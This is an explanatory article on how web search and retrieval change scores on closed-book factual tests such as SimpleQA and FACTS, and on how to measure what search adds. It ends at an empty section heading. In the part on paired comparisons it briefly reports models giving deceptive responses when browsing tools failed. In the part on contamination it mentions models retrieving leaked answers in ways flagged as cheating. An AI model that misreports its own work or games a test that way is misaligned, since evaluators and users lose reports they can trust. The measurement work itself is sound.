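# Retrieval, search tools and closed-book tests of what AI models know

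## What closed-book tests measure and how retrieval changes the task

A language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. During pretraining, its developers adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts a very large body of text well. In a closed-book test, the finished model answers factual questions without documents, a search engine or other tools, so a right answer can come only from its weights. An open-book test gives the model documents or lets it fetch them. The facts a model can produce from its weights alone are called its parametric knowledge, or stored knowledge.

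Different research systems once handled open-book and closed-book answering, but now these are usually two settings of one product. In OpenAI's developer documentation, one line in a request lets GPT-6 Astra, a current model, search the web. The same model can therefore have two scores on the same questions, tens of points apart, and a table of results may include either one.

### How facts get into the weights

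Language models learn facts as a by-product of prediction. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?*, illustrate this with T5, a Google model trained to restore words deleted from text. One example sentence, about Franklin D. Roosevelt's birth in January 1882, is missing most of his name. Weights that link a President Franklin, born in 1882, with the name Roosevelt fill the gap more reliably, so training strengthens that link. When someone later asks the model when Roosevelt was born and supplies no text, the answer has to come from that link. Roberts and colleagues point out that training doesn't guarantee the model will learn any particular fact, and their model produced realistic-looking inventions when it was unsure.

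*Memory in Large Language Models*, a survey by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), favours the view that the links are stored in the feed-forward layers. These blocks of the network behave roughly like a lookup table, in which a pattern in the input acts as the key and the associated content comes out. Researchers have rewritten single factual associations by making a small change to one of these layers, which supports the idea. Zhang and colleagues still call it a hypothesis, with exceptions. They also describe stored knowledge as robust for common patterns and fragile for rare facts.

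A cleaner demonstration that the facts come from the training text is to take them out of it. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) compares ordinary models with models that learned from anonymized text. On one closed-book test, a three-billion-parameter Llama model scored 40.3% after ordinary training and 3.8% after the anonymized kind; on another the figures were 39.7% and 1.9%. (Parameters are the weights, counted.)

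### One question in four set-ups

Few people could say offhand who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award, an engineering prize, in 2010. It was Michio Sugeno.

In a closed-book test, the model receives only the question. To answer correctly, the fact must have appeared in the pretraining text, the model must have retained it in a usable form, and the question's wording must elicit it. If any of these conditions isn't met, the model can decline to answer or give another engineer's name, which will look as plausible as the right one.

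Now the tester adds a gold document, one known to contain the evidence, such as a list of the award's recipients. The task becomes reading, and a model whose weights hold nothing about Sugeno can find the line for 2010 and copy the name. *NanoKnow* (2026) reports that every model in nanochat, a family of small models, gained a great deal from an answer passage. The relative gain was on average smaller for the larger models, which had more in memory to begin with. On SQuAD, a set of questions that people wrote from particular Wikipedia passages, the models did better with the original passage than with one from their own pretraining data. *NanoKnow* likens the original passage to an answer booklet and the pretraining passage to a textbook.

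With one retrieval step, the tester no longer picks the document. Retrieval means fetching text from a collection or the web and placing it in the model's input. In the design of Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, one network turns the question into a list of numbers and compares it with similar lists for 21 million passages of Wikipedia, each 100 words long. The closest few passages go to a second network, the generator, which writes the answer. For a question *x*, passages *z* and an answer *y*, the simpler version of the system computes

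p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z),

where the sum runs over the retrieved passages. Each passage counts in proportion to how well it matches the question. For the award, everything depends on whether the recipients' list is in the collection and ranks near the top. If the retriever returns passages about Frank Rosenblatt's life instead, the system has no second try.

The second factor in the formula, however, depends on the generator's own weights as well as the retrieved passages, so an open-book score reflects both. On one benchmark, Lewis and colleagues found that their system correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer.

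A search agent is a model that issues several queries, opens pages and decides when to stop. It might search for the award, open a page about the award's history, find no list of recipients there, and try again with different words. It can recover from a bad first result, which the one-step system cannot, but it can also accept an unreliable page or stop too early. Stored knowledge can affect the search here too. If the weights already link the award with Sugeno, the agent can search for his name and merely confirm it.

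Because these set-ups require such different things of a model, Zhang and colleagues recommend testing it in parallel with its parameters only, with retrieval from a fixed collection, and with live retrieval, using the same questions and timeline.

### From filling blanks to browsing the web

Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) began systematic testing of this kind of memory in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* They turned facts into sentences with a gap, such as "Dante was born in ___", and checked how highly a model ranked the right word among about 21,000 candidates. The best model they tried, Google's BERT-large, placed the right word in its top ten for 57.1% of a set of converted quiz-style questions. A database built for the purpose with supervised software reached 63.5%. Rewording a sentence sometimes improved the result and sometimes worsened it, so they regarded their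 results as a lower bound on what a model knows, a caution that applies to every closed-book test since.

Roberts and colleagues used ordinary questions instead of fill-in-the-gap sentences and called the task "closed-book question answering", by analogy with a student who has to memorize everything before an exam. Systems that could search a collection of documents were "open-book". On TriviaQA, a set of pub-quiz questions, T5's score rose with model size, from 29.1% at 220 million parameters to 50.1% at 11 billion. The automatic marking was a weak point. When Roberts and colleagues checked 150 answers it had rejected on another benchmark, Natural Questions, only 62% were really wrong. The rest were phrased differently from the answer key, missing from it, or replies to questions that nobody could answer without knowing when they were asked.

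Retrieval-augmented generation, the one-step system of Lewis and colleagues, came a few months later. It scored 44.5% on Natural Questions with a generator of 400 million parameters, against 36.6% for the best closed-book version of T5, which had 11 billion. Replacing its index also updated its answers without any retraining. Lewis and colleagues tested this with questions about 82 political offices that had changed hands between 2016 and 2018. The system named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly with a 2016 index of Wikipedia, and 68% of the 2018 leaders with a 2018 index. With the indexes swapped, accuracy fell to 12% for the 2016 leaders and 4% for the 2018 leaders.

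Search agents began with WebGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained on about 6,000 demonstrations of people using a text-only browser. At each step the model issued a command: run a search on Bing, follow a link, find a phrase, scroll, quote a passage for later use, or stop and write the answer. Its main task was writing paragraph-length explanations, but Nakano and colleagues also tried it on TriviaQA, where GPT-3 alone scored 58.7% and GPT-3 with WebGPT's output scored 69.5%. Some test questions closely resembled training questions. Where neither the question nor the answer overlapped with the training set, the scores were 39.0% and 52.4%, so GPT-3's memory looked weaker on new questions and browsing helped slightly more.

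### SimpleQA and its three grades

By 2024 the leading models scored too high on TriviaQA and Natural Questions for either test to distinguish between them. OpenAI built SimpleQA, the source of the award question, as a harder successor. It has 4,326 short questions and is described in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024). Each question has a single answer that should not change with time, so a writer had to ask "which city" rather than "where", or name a season of a television series rather than the series. The writer also looked at answers from four OpenAI models and could keep the question only if at least one was wrong. A second person then answered it independently, and OpenAI kept the question only if the two answers agreed and their sources came from at least two different websites. After a third person answered a random 1,000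 questions, Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% of the questions were faulty.

Another language model grades each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina in a 2022 World Cup match. "Wout Weghorst" is correct. An answer that names both Weghorst and Virgil van Dijk is incorrect, even if it hedges. "I don't know" and advice to search the internet both count as not attempted.

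The third grade, "not attempted", matters because models differ in how readily they guess. GPT-4o answered 38.2% of the questions correctly and left 1.0% unattempted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% correctly and left 35.0% unattempted, but it was right on 44.5% of the questions it attempted, against 38.0% for GPT-4o. Wei and colleagues calculate an F-score, the harmonic mean of the percentage correct overall and the percentage correct among attempts, and GPT-4o leads on it by 38.4 to 35.0. They concede that the F-score can reward guessing, and they offer an alternative that gives one point for a right answer, nothing for an unattempted one and −p for a wrong one. At p = 9, a model must be right on more than 90% of its attempts to score above zero, and none of the models in their study came close.

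OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) states that the company tested its models "without browsing". Later benchmarks in the same line also tested models closed-book. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) cut the set to 1,000 questions for use without tools, after its authors found wrong answers in the key and 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tests memory and search separately. Its memory test includes only questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia. Nearly every developer is likely to have used Wikipedia in pretraining, so a wrong answer is more likely to reflect poor recall than a fact missing from the training data.

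### The GLM-4-32B dispute

SimpleQA is a closed-book test only if whoever runs it keeps the model from looking up the answers. The questions are easy to look up because each had to have one stable answer supported by at least two websites, rules that also made them easy to mark. Wikipedia was among the sources for about 3,500 of the questions.

In April 2025 the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-4-32B-0414, a 32-billion-parameter model whose weights anyone can download. *GLM-4-0414 Model Series* (2025) gives it 88.1 on SimpleQA, ahead of DeepSeek-R1 at 83.9 and a version of GPT-4o at 82.8. These scores are much higher than the 38.2% GPT-4o got without search because every model had basic search and click tools. According to a note under the results table, the developers used a sample of nearly 500 questions and averaged three runs.

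In *SimpleQA Scores Are WAY off*, a discussion on the model's page at Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, the user phil111 objected that the benchmark was meant to test a model's "innate broad knowledge" and that posting a search-assisted score under its name was "flat out lying". The user asked the developers to remove the scores or print the closed-book ones beside them. The developers agreed about the original purpose but thought accurate questions could also be used to compare how models use the web. They cited precedent, including OpenAI's *New tools for building agents* (2025), which reports 90% and 88% for two models with search. The user replied that OpenAI also published closed-book scores, and that nearly every model scores between 80 and 90 with search, while scores without it range from 0 to about 65. The developers answered that they were looking at BrowseComp, a harder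 test that OpenAI designed for browsing.

The accusation of lying is wrong, because the developers' project page discloses the tools. The complaint about the narrow range has more basis, since the five models in the table score within 9.1 points of one another. The 88% score is still useful to someone who wants a product to look up simple facts, but it is not a substitute for a closed-book score, and a column headed only "SimpleQA" could lead readers to treat it as one.

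When a model can use search during a test, readers can't tell from the score alone what search added, what the model's memory contributed, or which of the two will matter in use.

Answering the first question requires comparing the 88.1 score with a closed-book run of the same model on the same questions. Kale (2025), in *Look It Up*, made that comparison for GPT-5-mini on 783 questions from another source, and accuracy rose from 52.3% to 84.6% when the model could search. The rise is a net figure, because where the model chose to search, 295 wrong answers became right and 33 right answers became wrong.

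Memory's contribution is harder to isolate when a model can search. The model may have had the answer in memory, or only enough information to write a good search query, and the final score is the same either way.

How much a model's memory matters depends on the job. phil111 cared about writing stories, where a model draws on many small facts that nobody would stop to look up. A service that answers questions from a product manual needs far less of this knowledge. Models can also rank differently on memory than on search. In tests by Cheng and colleagues, which use different questions for each, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 63.2% from memory and GPT-5 mini scored 16.0%. With a search tool, GPT-5 mini led by 67.9% to 63.9%.

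## Measuring what search adds to a score

A paired comparison measures how much search adds to a score by testing the same model on the same questions with search off and then on. Published figures often don't come from such a comparison. The two scores may come from different months, model versions or questions, in which case part of the difference has nothing to do with search.

### The paired comparison

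Both runs have to use the same version of the model, with the same instructions and the same limit on reasoning before it answers. A shared name doesn't guarantee the same version, because developers update models without renaming them. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* reports that o3 answered 49% of SimpleQA correctly without browsing. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) puts the figure at 54% and explains that its comparison values come from the latest versions of live models. GPT-4o's score rose from the 38.2% that Wei and colleagues measured to 44%. Subtracting an old closed-book score from a new search score wrongly attributes those five or six points to search.

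The questions and the grader have to stay the same too. Otherwise, a higher score on the second run may only reflect easier questions or a more lenient grader. Checking some of the grader's decisions on search answers by hand is worthwhile, since these answers may contain links and quoted material that closed-book answers lack.

For the closed-book run, the tester should remove the search tool and any mention of it, because leaving a broken tool in place tests how the model handles the failure. When OpenAI gave models browsing tasks and made the tools fail, it classed 61% of o3's responses as deceptive, compared with 11% for gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5. Earlier models had tended to invent information when a tool was unreliable.

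For the search run, the tester states the search engine, the date (because the web changes), and limits on how many queries the model may make, how many pages it may open and how much text it may read. The tester should also log whether the model searched or answered from memory.

A third run gives the model the gold document, so it doesn't have to find it. Suppose a model scores 40% closed-book, 85% with search and 95% with the gold document. Better searching could add about 10 points, and the last 5 are lost to misreading or to errors in the answer key. Suitable documents often exist already, such as the Wikipedia pages behind the memory part of FACTS.

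Abstentions should be reported separately from wrong answers. On SimpleQA without web access, gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% of the questions right and the older o4-mini got 24%. But gpt-5-thinking-mini got 26% wrong and left about half unanswered, while o4-mini got 75% wrong and left almost none unanswered. If search brought both models to 90% right and 10% wrong, their accuracy would rise by nearly the same amount, 68 points for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 66 for o4-mini, but wrong answers would fall by 16 points for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 65 for o4-mini. If search brought gpt-5-thinking-mini only to 70% right and 30% wrong, the model would answer far more questions correctly but also slightly more incorrectly.

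With closed-book accuracy *C* and search accuracy *S*, the two summary figures are

gain = S − C

share of missed questions recovered = (S − C) / (1 − C).

The denominator counts every question that the model got wrong or skipped without search. Both figures are net, so answers that search makes wrong offset those it corrects. In Kale's test of GPT-5-mini, search corrected 295 answers, or 79% of those missed closed-book, but the formula gives only 0.68, largely because 33 other answers went from right to wrong. A tester who keeps the results for each question can report corrected answers and new errors separately.

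### SimpleQA with and without search

OpenAI's publications yield four pairs of scores with and without search. Two pairs match the closed-book results that Wei and colleagues published in 2024 with the search results that OpenAI announced in March 2025. The other two match results from the o3 card with those for o3 with browsing in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). PersonQA is OpenAI's own set of questions about people, based on publicly available facts.

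| Model and questions | Closed-book | With search | Gain in points | Share of missed questions recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | 38.2% | 90% | 51.8 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o mini, SimpleQA | 8.6% | 88% | 79.4 | 0.87 |
| o3, SimpleQA | 49% | 95.4% | 46.4 | 0.91 |
| o3, PersonQA | 59% | 96.6% | 37.6 | 0.92 |

GPT-4o mini gained the most from search because it had the lowest closed-book score, which left it the most room to improve. The share recovered varies much less between models. Since the gain equals that share multiplied by 1 − *C*, a model that has memorized more gains fewer points from an equally good search. A smaller gain in a newer generation of models is therefore no evidence that search has become worse.

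With search, the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini falls from 29.6 points to 2. Most of this drop would occur if both models recovered the same share *R* of what they miss without search. The gap would then shrink to 1 − *R* times its former size, or 4.4 points for an *R* of 0.85. The observed gap is smaller because GPT-4o mini recovered a slightly larger share than GPT-4o did. OpenAI published the search scores as whole percentages, so the true gap could be between about 1 and 3 points. The result covers questions with one short, easily found answer and doesn't show whether small models can replace large ones more generally.

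The GPT-4o pairs don't isolate the effect of search. OpenAI describes the search versions as "fine-tuned search models", so the 51.8-point gain includes any effect of the extra training. A cleaner test would run the search version with its search switched off. GPT-4o's closed-book score had also risen to 44% by 2025, which lowers the gain to 46 points and the recovered share to 0.82. Using o3's later score of 54% lowers its gain to 41.4 points, but its share only falls from 0.91 to 0.90. When it is unclear which version was tested, the share is safer to quote because it changes less.

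The o3 pairs are better evidence because OpenAI itself compares the two sets of results and attributes the improvement to browsing. They also show how often o3 left questions unanswered. With browsing, its wrong answers on PersonQA fell from 33% of questions to 2.4%, and its unanswered questions fell from about 8% to 1%. On SimpleQA, it left almost no questions unanswered in either run, so the whole gain came from wrong answers that became right.

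None of these models is current, and OpenAI's recent system cards don't continue the comparison of browsing on and off. The hallucination section of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers only ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error. OpenAI counts how often the new model makes any error in them and how often it repeats the flagged one. OpenAI used the same measure for GPT-5.6 two months earlier. This measure tracks progress on known failures, but anyone who wants to know what search adds to GPT-6 Astra will have to test the model with and without it.

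### Error rates in long answers

A long answer makes many claims, so testers usually measure the share of claims that are wrong. For the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI took prompts from two public benchmarks: LongFact, which asks for detailed answers about broad concepts or particular people, places and things, and FActScore, which asks for biographies. o3 listed the factual claims in each answer. Other instances of o3, with access to a browser, then marked the claims in batches of ten as true, false or unsure.

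Each cell below shows the share of wrong claims with browsing off and then on, taken from the card's charts *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*.

| Model | Broad concepts | Particular people, places and things | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 1.1% → 0.7% | 1.4% → 0.8% | 3.7% → 1.0% |
| o3 | 5.9% → 4.5% | 7.9% → 5.1% | 24.2% → 5.7% |
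| o4-mini | 2.3% → 3.1% | 9.6% → 4.1% | 37.7% → 5.1% |

Browsing removed about three-quarters of the wrong claims in biographies by gpt-5-thinking and o3, but with broad concepts it removed only about a third of gpt-5-thinking's wrong claims and a quarter of o3's. This is roughly what one would expect, since a biography consists largely of dates, places and job titles, which a model can look up one at a time. Exact references are even harder to get right without search. According to Human Progress, GPT-5 got 39% of its citations wrong without internet access. With browsing on, o4-mini actually made more errors about broad concepts, but the difference of 0.8 points may be noise.

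Search also did less to even out the models than it did on SimpleQA. In biographies, o3 with a browser still made more errors than gpt-5-thinking without one. Giving both models a browser cut the gap between them from 20.5 points to 4.7, but o3 still made 5.7 times as many wrong claims, only slightly down from 6.5 times. Whether search "closed the gap" between two models therefore depends on whether the gap is measured in points or as a ratio.

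Claim-level error rates have two problems. The grader in this test also used the web, so an error on a popular page could enter an answer and then pass the check, making the runs with browsing look more accurate than they were. A model can also lower its error rate by making fewer and safer claims. OpenAI checked for this on ordinary ChatGPT prompts in *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*. gpt-5-thinking made almost as many correct claims per response as o3 (7.2 against 7.7), and far fewer of its responses contained a major error (4.8% against 22.0%).

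Hallucination rates reported for GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, can be confusing because they appear to use different units. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives a rate below 1% with browsing in each of five domains, including tax and law. *GPT‑5.2* (2025), a commentary that relays a report by Mashable, gives an average of 10.9%, falling to 5.8% with browsing. Aigazine attributes both kinds of figure to the card, with 0.8% of claims wrong and 5.8% of responses containing at least one major error. The 10.9% and 5.8% figures are therefore almost certainly shares of responses, which would mean that browsing prevented a little under half of the flawed ones.

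### Why the two FACTS scores can't be subtracted

In FACTS, published in December 2025, GPT-5 scores 55.8% on the memory part, called Parametric, and 77.7% on Search. The 21.9-point difference does not measure what search adds, because the two parts use different questions and Cheng and colleagues built them in different ways.

For Parametric, they started with questions that many users had shown an interest in and chose those on the least common topics. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted answers using search, and they kept a question only if a Wikipedia page supported the draft. They then dropped every question that any of five models with public weights answered correctly closed-book. Three human annotators checked each remaining question. The final set has 2,104 questions about single obscure facts, such as the boiling point of triphosgene or who played harmonica on the theme of *The Rockford Files*.

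Most of the 1,884 Search questions need several steps. People wrote 328 of the questions and were told to avoid any that a single search could answer. Another 932 began as simple questions from Wikipedia, and software then replaced a name with a description, so "John Lennon" might become "Yoko Ono's spouse". A further 268 combine several Wikipedia articles, such as a question about the sum of the birth years of three Olympic boxers. The remaining 356 follow chains of relations in Google's Knowledge Graph, a database of people, things and the links between them. Finally, Cheng and colleagues removed every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without search.

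That last filter allows a check of the subtraction for one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its closed-book score on the Search questions must be near zero, because the questions it answered correctly without search were removed. With search it scored 60.0%, so its real gain on these questions is close to 60 points, or slightly less because it would probably get a few right by luck on a second closed-book try. Subtracting its Parametric score of 30.7% instead gives 29.3 points, about half the real gain. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the same subtraction gives 0.7 points, which would suggest that search adds almost nothing.

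The graders also differ, with Gemini 2.5 Pro marking the Parametric answers and Gemini 2.0 Flash marking the Search answers. These differences are not a fault in FACTS, because Cheng and colleagues average the two scores with those of two other parts and never present the gap between Search and Parametric as the effect of search.

They do report one true pair of scores, with and without search. On the questions with replaced names, before the final filter, Gemini models of the time scored 30% without search and 38% with it. Search therefore recovered 0.11 of the missed questions, far below the 0.84 to 0.92 in OpenAI's results. The models also differed, so the gap can't be attributed to the questions alone, but a model has more chances to go wrong when it must first work out who "Yoko Ono's spouse" is. The share recovered depends on the model, the search tool and the set of questions together,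 so it shouldn't be assumed to hold for harder questions.

### Errors in the answer key

Even in a properly paired comparison, mistakes in the answer key can make search look less effective than it is. Wei and colleagues estimate that roughly 3% of SimpleQA questions are faulty. If no model gets credit for those questions, the highest possible score is 97%, and o3 with browsing is within 1.6 points of it. The formula should then use 0.97 instead of 1 in its denominator, which raises the share recovered from 0.84 to 0.88 for GPT-4o and from 0.91 to 0.97 for o3.

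If an answer in the key came from a mistaken Wikipedia page, a model that copies the page gets a point and a model that checks further may lose one. This appears to have happened to ChatGPT agent, an OpenAI product that browses and carries out tasks online. It scored 91.4% on SimpleQA, below the 95.4% of o3 with browsing. OpenAI looked into the difference and found cases where the agent's more thorough research had exposed possible flaws in the key, including some where Wikipedia may be inaccurate. OpenAI doesn't say how many of the four points these cases explain. Still, when models all score above 90% with search, their ranking may partly reflect which models' answers match the key's mistakes.

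SimpleQA Verified, the corrected version by Haas and colleagues, reduces the problem. The corrections matter even more for search runs than for closed-book ones, because search scores are much closer to the ceiling. It also helps that the new version has fewer near-duplicate questions. The original set had 119 questions about Colombian municipalities, 2.8% of the total, and an agent that found one good website could have answered them all and gained almost three points.

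### Answers posted online

Benchmarks are often public, and a model that can browse may come across the questions together with their answers. Researchers call this search-time contamination. It raises the score of the search run and leaves the closed-book run untouched, so the gain comes out too large. (Answers that entered the model's memory during training have the reverse effect.)

What counts as contamination depends on what the test is for. On SimpleQA, a model may find the answer in a Wikipedia article, and only finding a copy of the benchmark itself would contaminate the score. The ChatGPT Agent card uses a wider definition for tests of reasoning, where a score is contaminated if the model retrieves a solution it was meant to work out, whatever the source. In these cases, OpenAI notes the known or suspected contamination and, where relevant, plots only models without browsing.

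By December 2025 OpenAI had a more elaborate procedure for one of its biology tests, which asks models to find the mistakes in 108 laboratory protocols. When it runs the test with browsing, it filters out results from a list of blocked sites, uses a classifier to flag transcripts that look like cheating, and has people review every flagged case. A blocklist covers only the sites someone thought to list, so the transcript review is probably more important. For another test, OpenAI relies on unpublished questions it wrote with a partner.

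Leaked answers inflate scores more on harder benchmarks. Suppose a model finds leaked answers to 3% of the questions. If it would have got 90% of those right anyway, its score rises by 0.3 percentage points. If it would have got only 20% right, its score rises by 2.4 points. Leaks are therefore a minor concern for search scores on SimpleQA but a serious one for difficult sets such as Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions.

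A tester can estimate how much answers found online raise a score by repeating the search run with the sites that contain them blocked. If a benchmark has public and private halves, as both parts of FACTS do, the tester can also compare the gain from search on each half. If the halves are equally difficult, a clearly larger gain on the public questions would suggest that models are finding the answers. The main FACTS scores average the two halves, so they can't be used for this comparison.

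### The search engine and the number of searches

Cheng and colleagues gave every model the same search engine, Brave, and the same description of it. This makes the models comparable, but GPT-5's 77.7% is its score with Brave, and it could score higher or lower with OpenAI's own search. A company choosing a product needs the score with the search tool that comes with it, while someone studying models needs scores from a common tool, and both need the report to name the search engine.

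In FACTS, models that searched more didn't consistently score higher. Each model decided when to call the search tool, and the averages ranged from 3.17 searches per question for GPT-4.1 to 4.74 for Grok 4 Fast, which scored 67.3%. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash searched almost equally often, 3.39 and 3.38 times per question, but scored 83.8% and 60.0%.

These averages can't show how a search limit would affect any one model. Models may well search longest on the questions they find hardest, so even within one model's results, long searches could accompany wrong answers without causing them. To isolate the effect, a tester has to run the same model on the same questions with a maximum of one search, then three, then ten. If accuracy levels off after three, a test that allows only three searches will give about the same score as one that allows ten. If accuracy is still rising at ten, the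 gain measured there is a lower bound on what the model could get from search.

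## Finding where a search-assisted answer goes wrong

When a model with search gets a question wrong, it may not have searched, it may have searched for the wrong thing, or it may have received the right page and misread it. Each failure needs a different fix, but evaluators can't tell which one occurred from the final score. They can find out from a log that records every query, the results returned, the text passed to the model and the final answer.

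Producing a search-assisted answer takes six steps. The model decides whether to search, writes a query, gets results from a search engine, judges which sources to trust, works out an answer from them, and either gives that answer or says it doesn't know.

### A simple model of accuracy

Suppose a model searches on 90% of questions (*s*), finds the evidence on 85% of those (*r*) and uses that evidence correctly 95% of the time (*u*). It is right on 40% of the questions it doesn't search (*m*) and on 10% of those where search finds nothing (*g*). Its accuracy is

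A = s × [r × u + (1 − r) × g] + (1 − s) × m

= 0.90 × [0.85 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.10] + 0.10 × 0.40 ≈ 0.78.

Here *r* covers both the query and the search engine, and *u* covers both judging the sources and reading them.

Out of 1,000 questions, the model gets about 220 wrong. In 122 of these, search found nothing, in 60 the model never searched, and in 38 it had the evidence but misused it. The table shows how the results would change if one step were perfect and the others stayed the same.

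| Improvement | Accuracy | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Search on every question | 82.3% | 4.2 |
| Find the evidence on every search | 89.5% | 11.5 |
| Use found evidence correctly every time | 81.9% | 3.8 |

Finding evidence is the step most worth working on because it has the most room for improvement. Raising either *r* or *u* by one percentage point adds 0.77 points to accuracy, but *r* is 15 points short of perfect, while *u* is only 5 points short.

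The first row is based on the assumption that search would work as well on the questions the model now answers from memory as it does on the rest. This model is right 82% of the time when it searches, so even under that assumption, more searching would help only if the model gets fewer than 82% of those questions right from memory. If it gets 95% of them right, forcing it to search would lower its score.

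A tester can estimate all five numbers by labelling a sample of logs, including those with right answers. With 200 questions, an estimate of 85% for *r* has a margin of error of about 5 points. The estimates for *m* and *g* are much rougher because each uses only 20 or 30 questions.

### Deciding to search

If the model didn't search, the log contains no search call. Whether that was a mistake depends on the question. The simplest test uses questions whose answers changed after the model's training data ended, because an answer from memory will be out of date. For older facts, the tester can force a search on the questions the model chose to answer from memory and see whether accuracy rises.

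Kale ran the first kind of test in November 2025 on GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The 288 questions asked for facts such as the current head of a company or government, and included cues such as "currently". Each model could search at most twice per question. GPT-5-mini searched on 87.5% of the questions and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 91.0%, so both usually searched when they needed to. Yet GPT-5-mini answered only 68.4% correctly and Claude Haiku 4.5 only 60.8%.

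Every answer given without a search was wrong. GPT-5-mini made about 91 errors, 36 without searching and 55 after a search. Claude Haiku 4.5 made about 113, 26 without searching and 87 after a search. Both models therefore made more errors at the later steps than by failing to search.

Kale used the 783 older questions to simulate a rule that lets the model search only when its stated confidence in its closed-book answer is below a threshold. Accuracy peaked at a threshold well below the one at which the model searches for every question, which fits the point that searching can hurt where the model's memory is already good. A model can't search for every statement in a long answer, so it needs a rule like this.

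Kale's count of how search changed GPT-5-mini's answers to these older questions (295 corrected, 33 spoiled) is less reliable than the overall scores. The count covers the 681 questions on which the model searched, and the model had answered 243 of those correctly closed-book. Even if it had also answered the other 102 questions correctly, its closed-book accuracy would be 44%, below the 52.3% that Kale reports.

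### Writing the query

A bad query often leaves out a name, a date or a condition from the question. In other cases the model repeats nearly the same query several times, or searches only for its own first guess. A person can write a better query and run it through the same search engine. If the missing evidence appears, the model's query was the problem.

Kale blames weak queries for many of the errors that models made after searching. This has some support, because Kale had checked that a simple query put each answer within Google's top one or two results. But the models used their own developers' search tools, and Kale didn't examine the pages these returned, so the search tools or the models' reading of the pages could have caused the errors instead.

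To tell whether the query or the search engine is at fault, a tester needs a fixed collection of documents and must know which ones contain the evidence. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) provides a collection of 100,195 web documents for 830 questions from BrowseComp, OpenAI's test of hard-to-find facts. For each question, people verified an average of 6.1 documents that together support the answer. Most of the other documents look relevant but don't help.

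With the same retriever (the program that ranks documents for a query), GPT-5 found 79.0% of the verified documents and GPT-4.1 found 36.9%. The difference must come from how the agents worded their queries and how long they kept searching. GPT-5 averaged 21.7 searches per question and GPT-4.1 averaged 8.7. Qwen3-32B, a smaller model with public weights, averaged less than one search despite instructions to use the tool, and it found 7.8% of the documents. When Chen and colleagues used the whole question as a single query, the top five results contained 14.5% of the verified documents, so finding the documents for questions this hard depends almost entirely on how the agent breaks the problem up.

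Persistence also matters within a single model. The open-weight model gpt-oss-20B has settings for how long it reasons. Moving from the low setting to the high one raised its searches per question from 1.9 to 23.9 and its correct answers from 13.4% to 34.6%. The gain could come from better queries, more queries or both, and telling these apart would require comparing the two settings after the same number of searches.

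### Retrieving evidence

If the log has a sensible query but no useful results, the engine or the collection is the likely cause. Changing only the retriever tests this directly. Chen and colleagues did this with BM25 and Qwen3-Embedding-8B. BM25, a method from the 1990s, ranks documents by the words they share with the query. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, like the retriever of Lewis and colleagues, compares lists of numbers, so it can match a passage that uses different words from the query. With either retriever, the agent received the first 512 tokens (word fragments) of each of the top five documents.

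| Model | Accuracy with BM25 | Accuracy with Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | 14.2 |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% | 14.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 20.8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% | 20.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0% | 28.7% | 9.6 |

GPT-5 gained 14 points while making slightly fewer searches, 21.7 instead of 23.2. In a later version of the paper, Chen and colleagues report that GPT-5 scored 59.9% with Google's search service. That score doesn't isolate the effect of the retriever, because Google searches the whole web, while the other two retrievers search a collection known to contain the evidence.

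The newer retriever's advantage may also be smaller in a larger collection. When Chen and colleagues enlarged theirs to 9.8 million documents, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 10.4% to 7.1% with Qwen3-Embedding-8B and rose from 3.5% to 5.4% with BM25, which narrowed the gap from 6.9 points to 1.7. They tested this with only two weak agents, so it is unclear how much of GPT-5's 14-point gap would remain.

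Retrieval failures also cause most of the errors commercial chatbots make on recent news. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots with search turned on, over 14 days in February 2026. The 2,100 multiple-choice questions came from same-day BBC reports in six languages. The best four chatbots scored between 90.4% and 95.6%, but scores were much lower in a smaller test without answer options. Over 70% of the errors came from retrieving the wrong source or no relevant one, compared with 55% in the worked example above.

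Some of these failures depend on language. Accuracy was 79% in Hindi and 89–91% in the other languages. When answering Hindi questions, the models cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet, and the English pages often gave different details. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, an article on the same audit, reports that nine of the ten most-cited sites were mainly in English, although five of the six BBC services publish in languages other than English. The problem appears in a log when the question is in one language and the sources are in another, so a tester who works only in English would miss it.

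### Judging sources

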